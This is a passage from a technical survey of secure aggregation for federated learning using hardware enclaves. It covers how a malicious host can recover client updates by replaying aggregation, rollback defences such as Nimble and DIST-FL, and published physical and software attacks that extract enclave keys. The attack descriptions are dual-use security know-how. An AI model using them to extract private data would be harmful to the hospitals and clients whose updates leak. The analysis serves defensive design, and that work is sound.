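A host can work out what a single client sent by rolling the enclave back, withholding that client's update from one of the two runs, and comparing the averages. If it only withholds the update, it gets one average over fewer clients, and if it only rolls the enclave back, it gets the same average twice.

Suppose three clients send 2, 4 and 9. The enclave averages them and outputs 5. The host rolls the enclave back, withholds the update of 9 and gets an average of 3. The three updates must add up to 3 × 5 = 15 and the two remaining ones to 2 × 3 = 6, so the missing update is 15 − 6 = 9. In general, if $G_1$ is the average of $k$ updates and $G_2$ is the average without client $j$, then

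$$W_j = k\,G_1 - (k-1)\,G_2.$$

This works for every parameter at once, so the host gets the complete update. If FedAvg weights clients by their number of examples, the host also needs those counts. To recover every update from 50 clients, the host needs 50 runs, one with all the clients and 49 that each leave out a different client, and it gets the last client's update by subtraction.

Setting a minimum number of updates per round doesn't help much. An enclave that requires at least 40 of 50 updates will still aggregate 49 if one is withheld. Requiring all 50 would prevent this, but then a single phone with a flat battery could stop the round.

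### Krum and the factorial bound

Krum outputs one client's whole update, so even an honest run reveals an update to the host, though not which client sent it. Wu and colleagues describe how the host can identify the sender and then obtain the other updates. Their version of Krum picks the update with the smallest median distance to the others. The host first aggregates all the updates, then repeats the aggregation with a different client left out each time. When the output changes, the host concludes that the client it just left out sent the previous output. It removes this client permanently and searches among the rest in the same way.

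That conclusion can be wrong, because leaving out one client also changes the scores of the others. Suppose the updates are 0, 1, 2, 6, 7 and 9, with $f = 1$. Krum in its usual form returns 2. Without the client that sent 0, it returns 7, so the host would wrongly name that client as the source of the 2. More runs can correct such mistakes, because a client can't be the source if a run without it still returns 2.

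Wu and colleagues put the number of runs for $k$ clients at up to $(k-1)!$. Finding the first owner takes at most $k-1$ attempts, and they multiply this by the number of attempts needed for the remaining clients. For 50 clients the result is about $6 \times 10^{62}$, which would make the attack impossible. But the host does one search after another, so the attempts add up instead of multiplying:

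$$(k-1) + (k-2) + \cdots + 1 = \frac{k(k-1)}{2}$$

For 50 clients this takes 1,225 attempts, or about 20 minutes at one second each. Correcting wrong names adds some runs, but Krum still protects against replay far less than the factorial suggests. An enclave that enforces Krum's minimum number of updates does slow the host down. With $f = 10$, Krum needs at least 23 updates, so the host can remove only 27 of the 50 clients before it has to try other combinations.

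### Voltran's round check

Voltran's enclave checks each update against the committee's round number, and its storage contract checks the round of each result. These checks don't prevent the host from aggregating the same round many times before it posts a result, because the updates carry the correct round number every time. The enclave's pseudocode has no step that closes a round after aggregation, so the host can do this without a rollback, by calling the program again with one fewer update. It can then post whichever of the correctly signed results it prefers. It can also keep aggregating the same round after posting, as long as it keeps the committee's next round number from reaching the enclave.

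Wang and colleagues argue that Voltran doesn't need to handle outdated enclave state because each aggregation is independent of the previous one. This is true for crash recovery, but it also means that the enclave has no record that an aggregation has already taken place.

Encryption limits the damage because the host sees only ciphertexts, and decrypting them requires the clients' shared key. But a single malicious client can decrypt them, and subtracting one result from another then reveals the honest clients' updates. One Voltran enclave took 46 seconds to aggregate 50 ResNet18 updates, so 50 such runs would take about 39 minutes.

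The enclave could delete its session keys after one aggregation and never save them to disk, so that old ciphertexts could no longer be decrypted. But the host could then pretend that the enclave had crashed. If the clients sent their updates again to a replacement, the host would get another run with a different set of inputs. To prevent this, clients would have to send each round's update only once and accept losing the round if the enclave really crashed.

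### Counters, ROTE, Narrator and Nimble

The usual remedy for rollback is a counter that can only go up. Whenever the enclave saves its state to a file, it increases the counter and writes the new value into the file. If the counter is at 12 and the host supplies a file numbered 11, the enclave stops.

Finding a safe place to keep the counter is difficult. *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* notes that SGX's own counter is deprecated. A separate security chip, the Trusted Platform Module, can provide one, but a malicious host can connect the enclave to a chip in another machine (a cuckoo attack).

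ROTE (2017) therefore keeps the counters on a group of other machines with enclaves. Narrator (2022) is faster and removes a central point of trust present in ROTE. Nimble, a cloud service that Angel and colleagues built at Microsoft and several universities, keeps an append-only ledger instead. Wu and colleagues chose Nimble for DIST-FL because the servers need a shared history, not just a counter each.

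Nimble stores its ledger in ordinary cloud storage and adds a few small enclaves called endorsers. Each endorser holds the end of the ledger in its memory. A program that wants the latest entry does the following:

1. It sends a fresh random number.
2. The endorsers sign this number together with the end of the ledger.
3. The program accepts the entry from storage only if a majority of the endorsers have signed for it.

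The random number prevents the host from reusing old signatures, and endorsers have no command for returning to an earlier state. Any two majorities of endorsers overlap, so an entry that one majority has accepted can't disappear unnoticed. The program also signs each entry together with its position in the ledger, so the host can't copy an old entry to the end and present it as new.

For large files, Angel and colleagues store the data elsewhere and put only a hash in the ledger. The program saves the file first and then appends the hash. If it crashes between the two steps, the storage is one version ahead of the ledger, and the program appends the missing hash when it restarts. With storage spread over several regions, Nimble handled about 3,000 writes per second, each in about 30 milliseconds, while federated learning needs only an entry or two per round.

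According to *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting*, ROTE and Nimble stay consistent even if most hosts are malicious, because a restarted node can't restore an old saved state. The tradeoff is that they can't recover if most nodes crash at once. Narrator can recover from saved state, but only if a majority of its nodes are honest.

Sometimes a group has a good reason to roll back its model, for example after a faulty update has ruined it. In *It's a Feature, Not a Bug*, Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues (2025) point out that earlier defences treat every rollback as an attack, and propose a framework that allows rollbacks authorised by a policy. A federated-learning group could also append the old model to the ledger as a new entry, which restores the model without erasing the history.

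### Why a ledger doesn't stop withheld updates

Wu and colleagues first considered building an ordinary enclave-based aggregator on Nimble. One server, the leader, would collect the updates and append them to Nimble's ledger before its enclave revealed any result. This prevents replay, because the ledger accepts only one set of inputs for each round.

A ledger can prove that the leader didn't change its record of a round, but not that the record was complete. Suppose the leader's host withholds 13 of 50 updates from the start. The leader appends the other 37, and every server agrees on the round's single entry. The other servers can't tell whether the host dropped the missing updates or whether they never arrived.

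Appending all the updates is also slow, for the reasons given in the section on ledger storage. DIST-FL therefore adds a check on the inputs and appends only the aggregated model.

### A round in DIST-FL

DIST-FL has $2f + 1$ servers, each with enclaves, and tolerates up to $f$ malicious hosts. The servers take turns as leader or choose one at random. Clients attest the enclaves before training starts. A round then works like this:

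1. The enclaves read a random seed from the previous round's ledger entry. They all run the same selection program with this seed, so they all get the same list of participants.
2. The participants train the model and send their encrypted updates to the servers.
3. The leader's enclave sends the other servers a bitmap, a row of bits with a 1 for each update that has arrived and a 0 for each that hasn't.
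4. The other servers send the leader any updates it lacks, along with a confirmation.
5. Once $f + 1$ servers have confirmed, including the leader itself, the leader's enclave aggregates the updates.
6. The enclave encrypts the new global model and appends it to the ledger, together with a seed for the next round.
7. All the servers fetch the model from the ledger and pass it on to the clients.

Because at most $f$ hosts are malicious, at least one of the $f + 1$ confirmations comes from an honest server. If the leader's host withholds the 13 updates, that server sees zeros in the bitmap and supplies the missing updates. If the host blocks the honest servers' replies, there are never enough confirmations to continue. The host can therefore stall the round but can't bias the result.

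The ledger protects against replay. The host learns the result only after the ledger has accepted it, so it can't run the aggregation twice and subtract one result from the other. The host also gains nothing by redrawing the participants, because the next seed stays encrypted until it is in the ledger. In the first round, however, the leader uses a seed that it hasn't appended to the ledger, so a malicious host could redraw that round's participants. An implementation should put this seed in the ledger too.

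In one description of step 4, a server sends the missing updates separately from its confirmation, so the leader's host could deliver the confirmation and drop the updates. The confirmation should include a hash of every update the server supplies, so that the leader's enclave can wait for them all. The participants also seem to share a single encryption key for each round. If so, a malicious participant could give the key to a malicious host, which could decrypt everyone's updates without any replay, unless each client also encrypts its update with its own key.

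This protection increases the amount of data clients upload. A client can't predict which honest server will confirm the leader's bitmap, so it has to send its update to every server. With three servers, a ResNet18 client uploads about 128 MB per round instead of 43 MB, and with nine servers it uploads 384 MB.

Wu and colleagues also suggest ways to speed up DIST-FL. In one variant, the leader aggregates as soon as it has enough updates, without waiting for the others' confirmations. Wu and colleagues note that this could miss some updates, but it also lets the leader's host choose again which ones are missed. Another variant checks the rounds only occasionally or at the end of training, when a malicious host may already have read the updates.

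### Tests of the attacks and the defence

Wu and colleagues ran DIST-FL on 50 cloud machines with SGX in three cities. Each machine had two virtual processors, 4 GB of memory and a 200 Mbps connection. Together they simulated up to 3,400 clients.

In one attack, the host let through only 20 of 50 updates. In the other, the biased attack, it excluded all clients that had a certain kind of picture, such as trucks. The table gives the model's accuracy, which for the biased attack is measured only on the excluded kind of picture.

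| Attack | CIFAR-10, one enclave | CIFAR-10, DIST-FL | FEMNIST, one enclave | FEMNIST, DIST-FL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer participants | 72.0% | 86.6% | 74.0% | 82.4% |
| Biased participants | 12.5% | 84.0% | 15.2% | 81.6% |

The biased attack clearly does severe damage and DIST-FL clearly prevents it, but the exact numbers are less certain. Wu and colleagues write that the attack tests ran for 30 rounds, yet DIST-FL's 86.6% and 82.4% are identical to the accuracy they give for normal training over 1,000 and 500 rounds. Either the tests were much longer or these figures come from other runs. The harm from having fewer participants is surprisingly large, because the data in this test were spread randomly over the clients, so 20 clients should represent the other 30 fairly well. The paper calls its second dataset FEMNIST, which is a collection of handwriting, but describes ten classes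 of fashion pictures, which fits Fashion-MNIST instead.

None of the tests measured how much a host learns by replaying an aggregation. The missing measurement hardly matters for FedAvg, because the subtraction is exact apart from rounding. It would have been useful for Krum, to show how many runs the attack takes.

Wu and colleagues also compared the training time with that of a single enclave and two other designs. One puts every update through consensus, and the other uses multi-party computation, a cryptographic method in which three servers calculate with pieces of the data that reveal nothing on their own.

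| Design | Time | Accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| One enclave | 1,210 s | 84.2% |
| DIST-FL | 2,350 s | 84% |
| Multi-party computation | 2,097 s | 39%, then stopped |
| Consensus on every update | 2,480 s | 33%, then stopped |

DIST-FL matched the accuracy of a single enclave but took almost twice as long to train, so the paper's abstract is right that it matches a single enclave's performance only in terms of accuracy. The extra time seems acceptable for a model that takes 20 minutes to train on one enclave, and the alternatives were far slower.

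These comparisons depend heavily on model size. With a 0.9 MB model, a DIST-FL round took 1.7 times as long as a round with one enclave, and multi-party computation was slightly faster than DIST-FL. With a 13.1 MB model, DIST-FL took about twice as long as one enclave, while consensus on every update took 14 times as long, or 142 seconds per round. The 13.1 MB model is still less than a third of the size of ResNet18, so the tests don't show how DIST-FL performs with the larger models that Wang and colleagues used.

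The input check adds little overhead when the leader already has all the updates, because the servers exchange only bitmaps and confirmations. The overhead grows as the other servers have to supply more of the updates. Even when the leader started with none of the 50 updates, DIST-FL was about four times as fast as running consensus on every update.

In a test with nine servers, crashing four had no visible effect on training. When the leader crashed, training paused for about a second. When eight servers crashed together, training stopped, as it should, because a group of nine can tolerate only four failures.

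There is little evidence on how the number of servers affects speed. Wu and colleagues compared four, six and eight servers and found no difference, even when the servers reached consensus on every update. That is odd, since a leader with a 200-megabit connection has to send all the updates to seven other servers instead of three. Even numbers are also inefficient for this protocol, since eight servers tolerate three malicious hosts, the same number as seven. Wu and colleagues didn't time three servers, which is the smallest useful group and probably what most hospitals would start with.

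The prototype also differs from the design in how its servers reach agreement. It uses Damysus, an enclave-based consensus protocol, while the paper's security argument relies on Nimble. The timings are therefore for DIST-FL with Damysus, and a version with Nimble could be faster or slower.

### What DIST-FL takes for granted

DIST-FL needs an honest majority of hosts. If $f + 1$ hosts collude, they can supply all the confirmations themselves, and the leader can again withhold any update. Replay would still be difficult, at least in a version built on Nimble, because the endorsers would accept only one result per round.

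An honest majority is plausible if different organisations run the servers. All 50 machines in the tests belonged to one public cloud, which is fine for measuring speed. But in a real system set up this way, the cloud company would host every server, so putting them in three cities wouldn't make them independent. A group of hospitals should have different hospitals or different cloud companies run the servers.

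The protocol also assumes that honest clients and servers can reach each other within a known time, on the order of seconds or minutes. If an update reaches an honest server after that server has confirmed the bitmap, the round goes ahead without the update. An attacker who can slow a client's connection can therefore exclude that client without controlling any server. Waiting longer reduces this risk but makes every round slower. Clients with poor connections are at a disadvantage even without an attack.

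Wu and colleagues rely on a robust aggregation rule inside the enclave to handle malicious clients, and they assume that the system authenticates clients to keep out fake ones. They do not address side channels.

### Google's ledger

Google has worked on the same problem for systems in which one company operates all the servers. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) lists the subtraction attack, rollback and forking among the things a malicious operator could do. The operator could also surround one real client with fake clients that all send zeros, so that the sum equals the real client's update. DIST-FL's replicated ledger wouldn't help against this attack, because the operator would run the aggregation only once.

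Their answer is to combine enclaves with differential privacy, which adds random noise to a result so that it barely depends on any one client. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ in one client's contribution. A method $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every set $T$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in T] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in T] + \delta.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a tiny $\delta$, no result is more than about 1.1 times as likely with the client as without it. This holds even if all the other clients are fake, as long as the enclave adds the noise.

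However, the guarantee covers only a single run. An operator that repeats the run with fresh noise can average the noise away. In the simplest analysis, the values of $\varepsilon$ add up, so 100 runs at 0.1 guarantee only $\varepsilon = 10$, which allows a factor of about 22,000. Reusing the same noise $z$ doesn't help either. In the example with three clients, the operator would get the sums $15 + z$ and $6 + z$, which still differ by 9. The system therefore has to limit how often anyone can use an update.

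Google's ledger does this by controlling the keys. Despite the name, it is a long-running service inside an enclave, not a blockchain. Each client encrypts its upload so that only the ledger can grant access to it, and attaches a policy listing every computation that may use the data. When another enclave requests access, the ledger checks that enclave's attestation against the policy and keeps track of what it has already allowed. *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024), a paper by Google researchers, adds that clients no longer have to upload at the same time, because the encrypted updates can wait until the system is ready to process them.

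Google has since replaced the ledger. The documentation for its *confidential federated compute* code describes a key management service that stores the keys only in memory, on several machines. If the service restarts, nobody can ever decrypt the earlier uploads. A host therefore has no saved copy of the keys to roll back to, and losing some uploads is tolerable when millions of phones can send new ones. The service also tracks a privacy budget for each pipeline, rather than for each upload as the old ledger did, and protects that record against rollback.

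Wu and colleagues classify Google's design as safe against replay but open to biased selection, because the operator can still choose whose uploads to process. Eichner and colleagues promise only privacy, and differential privacy holds no matter which clients the operator leaves out. That is probably enough for a phone user, but it may not be enough for a hospital that joined a project to get a model that works for its own patients.

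### Clients as auditors

*Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* uses a single server with an enclave and has the clients check for rollback. Its training method, DP-FTRL, makes the noise in each round depend on the noise in earlier rounds. This reduces the total noise needed, but the enclave has to carry its state from one round to the next. If it saves the state to disk, the host can fork it. If it doesn't, a crash ends the training, and clients can't tell a real crash from a fake one that leaves the old enclave running in secret.

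In the proposed design, the server starts a new enclave for each round and gives it the record of all earlier rounds. The round then proceeds as follows:

1. The new enclave produces an attestation that includes a hash of the record it has loaded.
2. The server sends the attestation to a group of clients, the auditors, whom the previous round's enclave picked at random.
3. An auditor checks the attestation and signs it, unless it has already signed for the same record.
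4. If enough auditors have signed, the enclave picks the next auditors, adds its own entry to the record and aggregates the updates.

To run a round twice, a server needs two sets of signatures from the same group of auditors. Honest auditors sign only once, so only corrupt ones can appear in both sets. The server can't fill the group with its own fake clients, because the enclave chooses the auditors at random from a large pool of available clients.

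With 10 million clients and 10,000 rounds, if 10% of clients are corrupt and 10% drop out, the design needs 129 auditors per round. The chance of a privacy failure at any point in training is then at most one in 100 million, and so is the chance of an interruption. A threshold of 86 signatures meets both targets. Any two sets of 86 auditors share at least 43 members, more than the expected 13 or so corrupt auditors. Up to 43 auditors can be missing without stopping the round. Corrupt clients that refuse to sign count as missing, so the 10% dropout figure has to include them.

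Auditing requires little work from each client. An auditor receives about 5 KB and sends back 64 bytes, and an average client audits only 0.13 rounds over the whole training. The enclave's auditing code is about 700 lines without libraries, compared with 1,100 for ROTE and 2,300 for Nimble. Shorter code is less likely to contain mistakes, and the paper includes a formal verification of the basic protocol.

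The auditors check the server's state but not its choice of participants. The server still chooses them, within limits on how often each client can take part. Like Google's design, this one protects privacy but does not solve the bias problem.

A small group of ten hospitals can't supply 129 auditors, but all ten could audit every round and require seven signatures. Two conflicting sets of seven signatures would have at least four hospitals in common, so the scheme would tolerate three corrupt hospitals, or keep running with three offline. This is the same $3f + 1$ rule that applies to ordinary ledger nodes. DIST-FL would need only seven servers to tolerate three malicious hosts, but each would need an enclave.

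## What happens when an enclave is broken

The defences against rollback and withheld updates assume that the enclaves work. But researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from enclaves on commercial processors, including the master key of the blockchain that Akram and colleagues use.

The damage depends on what the attacker gets. An attacker who reads an enclave's memory during aggregation sees the decrypted updates, but the model stays correct and nobody notices. In Voltran, that memory also contains the private signing key and the clients' shared key, so the attacker can encrypt and sign their own model.

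A stolen attestation key is worse because the attacker can use it remotely. The attacker can extract the key from a server it owns and use it to pass off an ordinary program as a genuine enclave. Clients then accept the attestation and send their updates to the impostor. In Voltran, the committee would still have to choose the impostor as an execution node, but the committee would then give it the signing key too. The attacker can also use one stolen key to impersonate many machines, unless someone checks that each attestation comes from a different processor.

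An attacker may also be able to alter what a genuine enclave computes. Clients could then train on a false model unless someone repeats the computation.

| Design | If one enclave's memory leaks | If one enclave computes a false result |
|---|---|---|
| Kalapaaking and colleagues | The attacker sees all updates, which the hosts can probably read anyway | The other nodes outvote it, under the majority rule |
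| Akram and colleagues | The attacker can get the network's key and read all updates, including old ones | The other validators reject it |
| Voltran, one enclave | The attacker sees all updates and can forge a model | Clients accept a false model |
| Voltran, several enclaves | The attacker sees part of each update and can forge at least that part of the model | Part of the model is false |
| DIST-FL | The attacker sees all updates | Clients accept a false model when that enclave's server leads |

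DIST-FL handles a broken enclave poorly for a system with several servers, because the other servers check which updates reach the leader but don't repeat the aggregation. They already have the updates, so $f+1$ enclaves could each compute the model and compare hashes. If at most $f$ enclaves were broken, a false model would never get $f+1$ matching hashes.

### What memory accesses reveal

A host can learn something from an enclave without decrypting anything, because it can often see which memory addresses the enclave uses and in what order. This is a side channel, a leak through a program's behaviour instead of its output. *OLIVE* (Kato, Cao and Yoshikawa, 2022) shows what this leak reveals about federated learning.

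In ordinary FedAvg, the memory access pattern reveals nothing about the values in a client's update. The enclave adds every parameter of each update to the running total in order, so it accesses the same addresses whatever the values are.

Compressed updates can reveal information about a client's data to the host. In top-k sparsification, a client sends only its largest changes, each with its position in the model. Sending the top 1% of a ResNet18 update takes about 0.85 MB instead of 42.64 MB, at four bytes for each value and each position. When the enclave adds each value to the total at its position, the host can see the positions. These depend on the client's data because pictures of different classes change different weights.

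Kato and colleagues used the positions alone to infer which classes each client had. In a hospital network, these classes could be diagnoses. On CIFAR-100, where each client held two of the 100 classes, they were right about 90% of the time or more when clients sent the top 1.25% of changes. They were almost always right when clients sent only the top 0.3%, so stronger compression made the leak worse. The attacker needs some labelled data of the same kind, but ten pictures per digit were enough on MNIST. The attack worked less well when clients held many classes.

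The remedy is an oblivious algorithm, one whose memory accesses depend only on the size of its input. The simplest version touches every position in the total for each value it adds. With $n$ participants, $k$ values from each and $d$ parameters, this takes on the order of $nkd$ steps. OLIVE's faster algorithm never looks up a position in the total:

1. It puts all the received values in one list and adds a zero for every position in the model.
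2. It sorts the list by position, with a method that makes the same comparisons whatever the data are.
3. It goes through the list once and adds up values that share a position. The last entry for each position keeps the sum, and the others become dummies.
4. It sorts again, which moves the dummies to the end, and keeps the first $d$ entries.

Suppose a model has three parameters, and two clients send 0.5 and 0.1 for position 3. After the first sort, the list contains a zero for position 1, a zero for position 2, and the values 0.5, 0.1 and 0 for position 3. The third step adds the three values for position 3 to get 0.6. The host sees the same memory accesses as it would if the clients had sent values for positions 1 and 2.

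The number of steps is on the order of

$$(nk+d)\log^2(nk+d).$$

With 100 participants, a million parameters and the top 1% of changes, this is about 900 million steps, compared with a trillion for the simple version. Kato and colleagues measured a time of a few seconds for a model of this size, less than a tenth of what a general-purpose method for hiding memory accesses took. Sorting jumps around in memory, so it slows down badly when the list outgrows the processor's cache or the enclave's protected memory. In a test with 10,000 clients, aggregation took 290 seconds. Handling about 100 clients at a time reduced this to roughly 10 seconds.

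Voltran and the Secret Network contract use complete updates, so they don't reveal positions in this way. But OLIVE covers only averaging, and robust rules can leak for other reasons. A median that uses an ordinary sorting program makes different comparisons for different values. Krum can compute all its distances in a fixed order, but when the enclave copies the winning update, the host sees which client's memory is read and learns whose update became the global model. The enclave can prevent this by reading every update again and keeping only the winner, which requires one more pass over the data.

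Newer hardware is still vulnerable to this kind of attack. TDXRay, a 2026 side-channel attack on Intel TDX, runs entirely in software on the host. The attacker is a malicious or compromised cloud operator, the party TDX is meant to keep out.

### The attacks on memory buses

An attacker who can open the server can also read an enclave's access patterns from the connection between processor and memory, as Lee, Jung and colleagues showed in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2020). *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) cites a cost of about $170,000 for the equipment used in that attack, while its own device costs less than $1,000 in second-hand parts.

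The recent attacks exploit the way server processors encrypt memory. If an enclave writes the same data to the same address twice, the ciphertext is the same both times. Someone watching the memory traffic can recognise repeated values and eventually work out secret keys. SGX on older desktop processors prevented this by varying the encryption with every write, but it supported only 512 MB of encrypted memory. Intel gave up this protection on servers to support up to 1 TB, which lets one machine aggregate fifty BERT updates.

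Researchers published three such attacks in 2025. WireTap and TEE.fail only read memory traffic. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, also changes what the enclave reads from memory. It uses a device that costs less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven.

| Attack | Affected hardware | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| WireTap | SGX on third-generation Xeon processors with DDR4 memory | The attacker gets the attestation key |
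| Battering RAM | SGX on the same processors, and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | The attacker reads and changes protected memory |
| TEE.fail | SGX and TDX on fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6, and SEV-SNP on AMD Zen 5, with DDR5 | The attacker gets attestation keys on Intel, and an application's signing keys on AMD |

The Xeon Gold 6330 in Voltran's prototype belongs to the third generation, so the first two attacks apply to it.

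All three attacks require brief physical access to a server. A forum post, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, puts WireTap at under 45 minutes and TEE.fail at about 15. Its author works at Ritual, a company building a blockchain on TEEs, and writes that the problem applies to Ritual too. Once attackers have the attestation key, they no longer need the server. The smart contracts that verify attestations on the blockchain don't help, because the signature on a forged attestation is valid. The TEE.fail researchers got Automata's contracts to accept a forged attestation on a test network.

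Intel (2025) considers these attacks outside the protection SGX offers and did not plan to assign them a vulnerability number. It points to an integrity mode on fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors that adds protection against attacks like Battering RAM. The mode is aimed at attackers who change memory, not those who only read it. SecurityWeek reported that AMD also treats physical attacks as out of scope. A microcode update can't change how the processor encrypts memory, so servers already in use will remain vulnerable.

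This is consistent with what the manufacturers promised, but people use the hardware in situations the promise doesn't cover. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's technology, explains that its security model assumes the cloud company might misuse its control of the software, but not its physical access to the machines. In a federated-learning group where each hospital runs a server, the hospital with physical access to a server may be the one that wants to read the updates.

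### Secret Network's master key

All validators on the Secret Network blockchain hold its consensus seed. In 2022, van Schaik, Seto and colleagues extracted this seed from an enclave by exploiting a flaw in some Intel processors (*SGX.Fail*). The attack required control of a host's software but no physical tampering. The flaw became public on 9 August, the researchers told SCRT Labs on 3 October, and the nodes upgraded on 2 November. Secret Network stated that, to the best of its knowledge, nobody had exploited the flaw maliciously, but copying the seed would leave no trace on the blockchain.

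Anyone with the seed could have read every private transaction on Secret Network since the chain began, Blockworks reported in *Secret Network Crypto Transactions Not So Secret After All*. For a federated-learning contract, those transactions are the clients' updates, which stay on the ledger permanently. In Voltran, by contrast, an attacker who later steals a session key can decrypt the session's traffic only if someone saved it.

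The model would have stayed correct, because someone with the seed can read what the validators process but can't make two thirds of them approve a false result.

The seed leaked again in 2025, when the WireTap researchers joined Secret Network's test network with a forged attestation and the network sent it to them. Chuang and colleagues didn't need a forged attestation. They took a node's private key directly from its enclave and used it to obtain the master key. Secret Network responded to WireTap and Battering RAM by pointing to protective measures in its 1.22 upgrade. According to the Ritual engineer's post, nodes on Microsoft's Azure cloud can now join without manual approval, while all others need a place on an approved list or a vote.

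### A break without physical access

Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, used only software to extract the secret that AMD's EPYC Milan processors use to derive their attestation keys. Milan was the first generation to support SEV-SNP. The attacker needs full control of the host, including its firmware, which these designs expect a malicious host to have.

A client can't protect itself here by rejecting machines with outdated firmware, as it normally could, because an attacker can use the stolen secret to produce valid attestations for any firmware version, including future ones. A cautious group would have to reject Milan processors altogether, or accept only those whose operators it trusts. Shen and Qin reported the final part of the attack in April 2026. AMD replied that one of its experts saw no need for action, because the attack depends on a vulnerability it had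 already disclosed. That seems a weak reason, since the researchers showed that the old vulnerability still lets an attacker break attestation completely.

The result also affects attested training. Guo and colleagues' ExclaveFL relies on a separate security processor to keep the signing key from the client's owner, but on Milan an owner can defeat that protection. Physical attacks are a problem here too, because clients keep their own machines and a hospital that wants to submit an invented update has all the time it needs to open its server.

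### More enclaves, more places to steal from

Replicating a computation across several enclaves protects its result but makes the clients' updates more likely to leak. If five enclaves compute the same model and the group accepts the majority's answer, an attacker has to break three of them to change the answer but only one to read the updates.

Suppose an attacker can break each enclave with probability $p$, independently of the others. If $n$ enclaves hold the same key, the key leaks with probability

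$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If each of five enclaves has an independent chance $p = 5\%$ of being broken, the chance that the key leaks is about 23%, while the chance of a false majority is about 0.1%. With 100 enclaves, the chance of a leak is more than 99%. Real breaks aren't independent, since one flaw can affect every processor of the same type. And if anyone may join the network, the attacker can bring a machine it has already broken.

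To prevent biased selection, DIST-FL needs servers run by independent organisations, but each server's enclave can read all the updates. Putting three servers in three hospitals gives good protection against a host that withholds updates, but it also gives three hospitals the chance to break an enclave. With a single cloud provider, fewer people would have access to the machines, but the provider could withhold any updates it liked.

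Using both Intel and AMD processors helps against some attacks. The flaw behind the 2022 leak affected only Intel, and Shen and Qin's attack affects only AMD. A group that compared results from both makes would notice a false model, though it would need a third machine to tell which result was right. The programs should use whole numbers, as on Secret Network, so that rounding doesn't make honest machines produce different results. Mixed hardware helps keep updates secret only if each machine receives just part of every update, as in DeTA. If both makes hold whole updates, a flaw in either can expose them. TEE.fail affects both makes, so mixing them doesn't stop an attacker who can reach all the machines.

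### Changing and dividing keys

Changing keys regularly limits a leak to the period when the leaked key was in use, but an attacker who has an old key can still decrypt anything encrypted with it. If a ledger stores the encrypted updates, using one long-lived key for all rounds is about the worst choice, because a single leak would expose the updates from every round. Each round should therefore use fresh session keys, and enclaves should delete them afterwards.

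Threshold keys, like the one that Ekiden's committee divides among its members, are harder to steal. But the committee gives a short-term key to any enclave with a valid attestation, so an attacker with a stolen attestation key could forge an attestation that looks valid and request a short-term key. Ekiden's cap on requests would limit how much the attacker gets, unless the attacker can pose as many different nodes.

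The enclave that aggregates also still needs the decrypted updates. Dividing the key does nothing for data that is already in its memory.

### Checking who owns the machine

Most networks reacted to the 2025 attacks by restricting who may run a node. Ritual's engineer found that every network to publish a response either already had such restrictions or added them. Attestation alone doesn't support these restrictions very well, because it proves what program is running but not where. For example, Google publishes the firmware for its confidential virtual machines, and the engineer points out that someone could run it at home and get an Intel TDX attestation that looks just like one from Google's data centre.

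In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) proposes that the organisation that owns a machine sign a certificate for its processor's unique identifier. A client then checks the attestation as usual and confirms that its identifier matches the one in the certificate. An attacker can't combine a hospital's certificate with an attestation from the attacker's own server, because the identifiers differ. This works even if the attacker has extracted that server's attestation key, since the manufacturer's certificate ties the key to that server's processor. The organisation can also revoke a certificate without waiting for the manufacturer.

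The check added about 5 milliseconds to verification on Intel hardware. Alternatives that rely on a separate security chip or its virtual equivalent take 300 to 550 milliseconds. Intel offers a similar scheme, Platform Ownership Endorsements, for SGX and TDX, while TEE Anchor also covers AMD and Arm. Sakurai tested the Arm version only in emulation, because no hardware was available.

Such a certificate is only as trustworthy as the organisation that signs it, and Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who have physical access to its machines. A certificate from one hospital therefore proves very little to other hospitals that don't trust it. The hospitals could rent machines from a cloud company with guarded data centres, but they would then depend on its staff and on the authorities that can give it orders. According to the Ritual engineer's post, the US government issued more than 11,000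 national security letters in 2023. These are demands for records, and a company that receives one may not tell its customers about it.

### Proving the sum

A proof of correct aggregation would keep the model correct even if every enclave were broken. In *zkFL-Health*, clients first commit to their updates, and the proof must show that the aggregator combined exactly those updates.

The experiments simulated five hospitals. On chest X-rays, a network with 8 million parameters reached an AUC of 0.864, compared with 0.865 for ordinary federated learning. For predicting deaths in intensive care, the figures were 0.852 and 0.855. The results should be nearly equal because a proof doesn't change the arithmetic.

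| Model | Time to make the proof, A100 graphics processor | Time to make the proof, ordinary processor |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million parameters | 45.2 s | about 10 min |
| 23 million parameters | 112.5 s | about 25 min |

The proof is 128 bytes long and takes less than 10 milliseconds to check. Checking it on Ethereum uses about 240,000 gas, or $14 at the prices used for the other systems.

These times are less impressive than they look, because the proof covers only the metadata and the logic of adding up the updates, not the full sum over 8 million parameters. The version that was timed relies on the enclave for the rest. A broken enclave could therefore still produce a wrong sum, which the proof was supposed to rule out. The earlier claim that such a design needs the enclave mainly for secrecy holds for the protocol as described, but not for the timed version.

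The experiments also assumed a TEE, such as Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, instead of running one. Nitro Enclaves can't use a server's graphics processor. Making the proof requires the decrypted updates, so making it on an A100 outside the enclave would expose them to the host. The ten-minute figure for ordinary processors may be closer to what a hospital group would get.

Even a complete proof wouldn't make a leaked update private again. Once an enclave is broken, an update is protected only by what the client did before sending it, such as adding noise for differential privacy. This noise can make the model considerably worse. In the chest X-ray test, differential privacy with $\varepsilon = 2$ lowered the AUC from 0.865 to 0.760. Noise that each client adds separately usually harms the model more than noise that an enclave adds once to the total, so a group that stops trusting its enclaves also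 loses some accuracy.

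## Comparison with designs that need no trusted hardware

A group that doesn't want to rely on Intel or AMD can hide updates with cryptography, or have several servers do the aggregation and check one another. In published comparisons, enclaves are much faster than the cryptographic methods, but the differences are smaller than they first appear, especially for plain averaging.

### Averaging without an enclave

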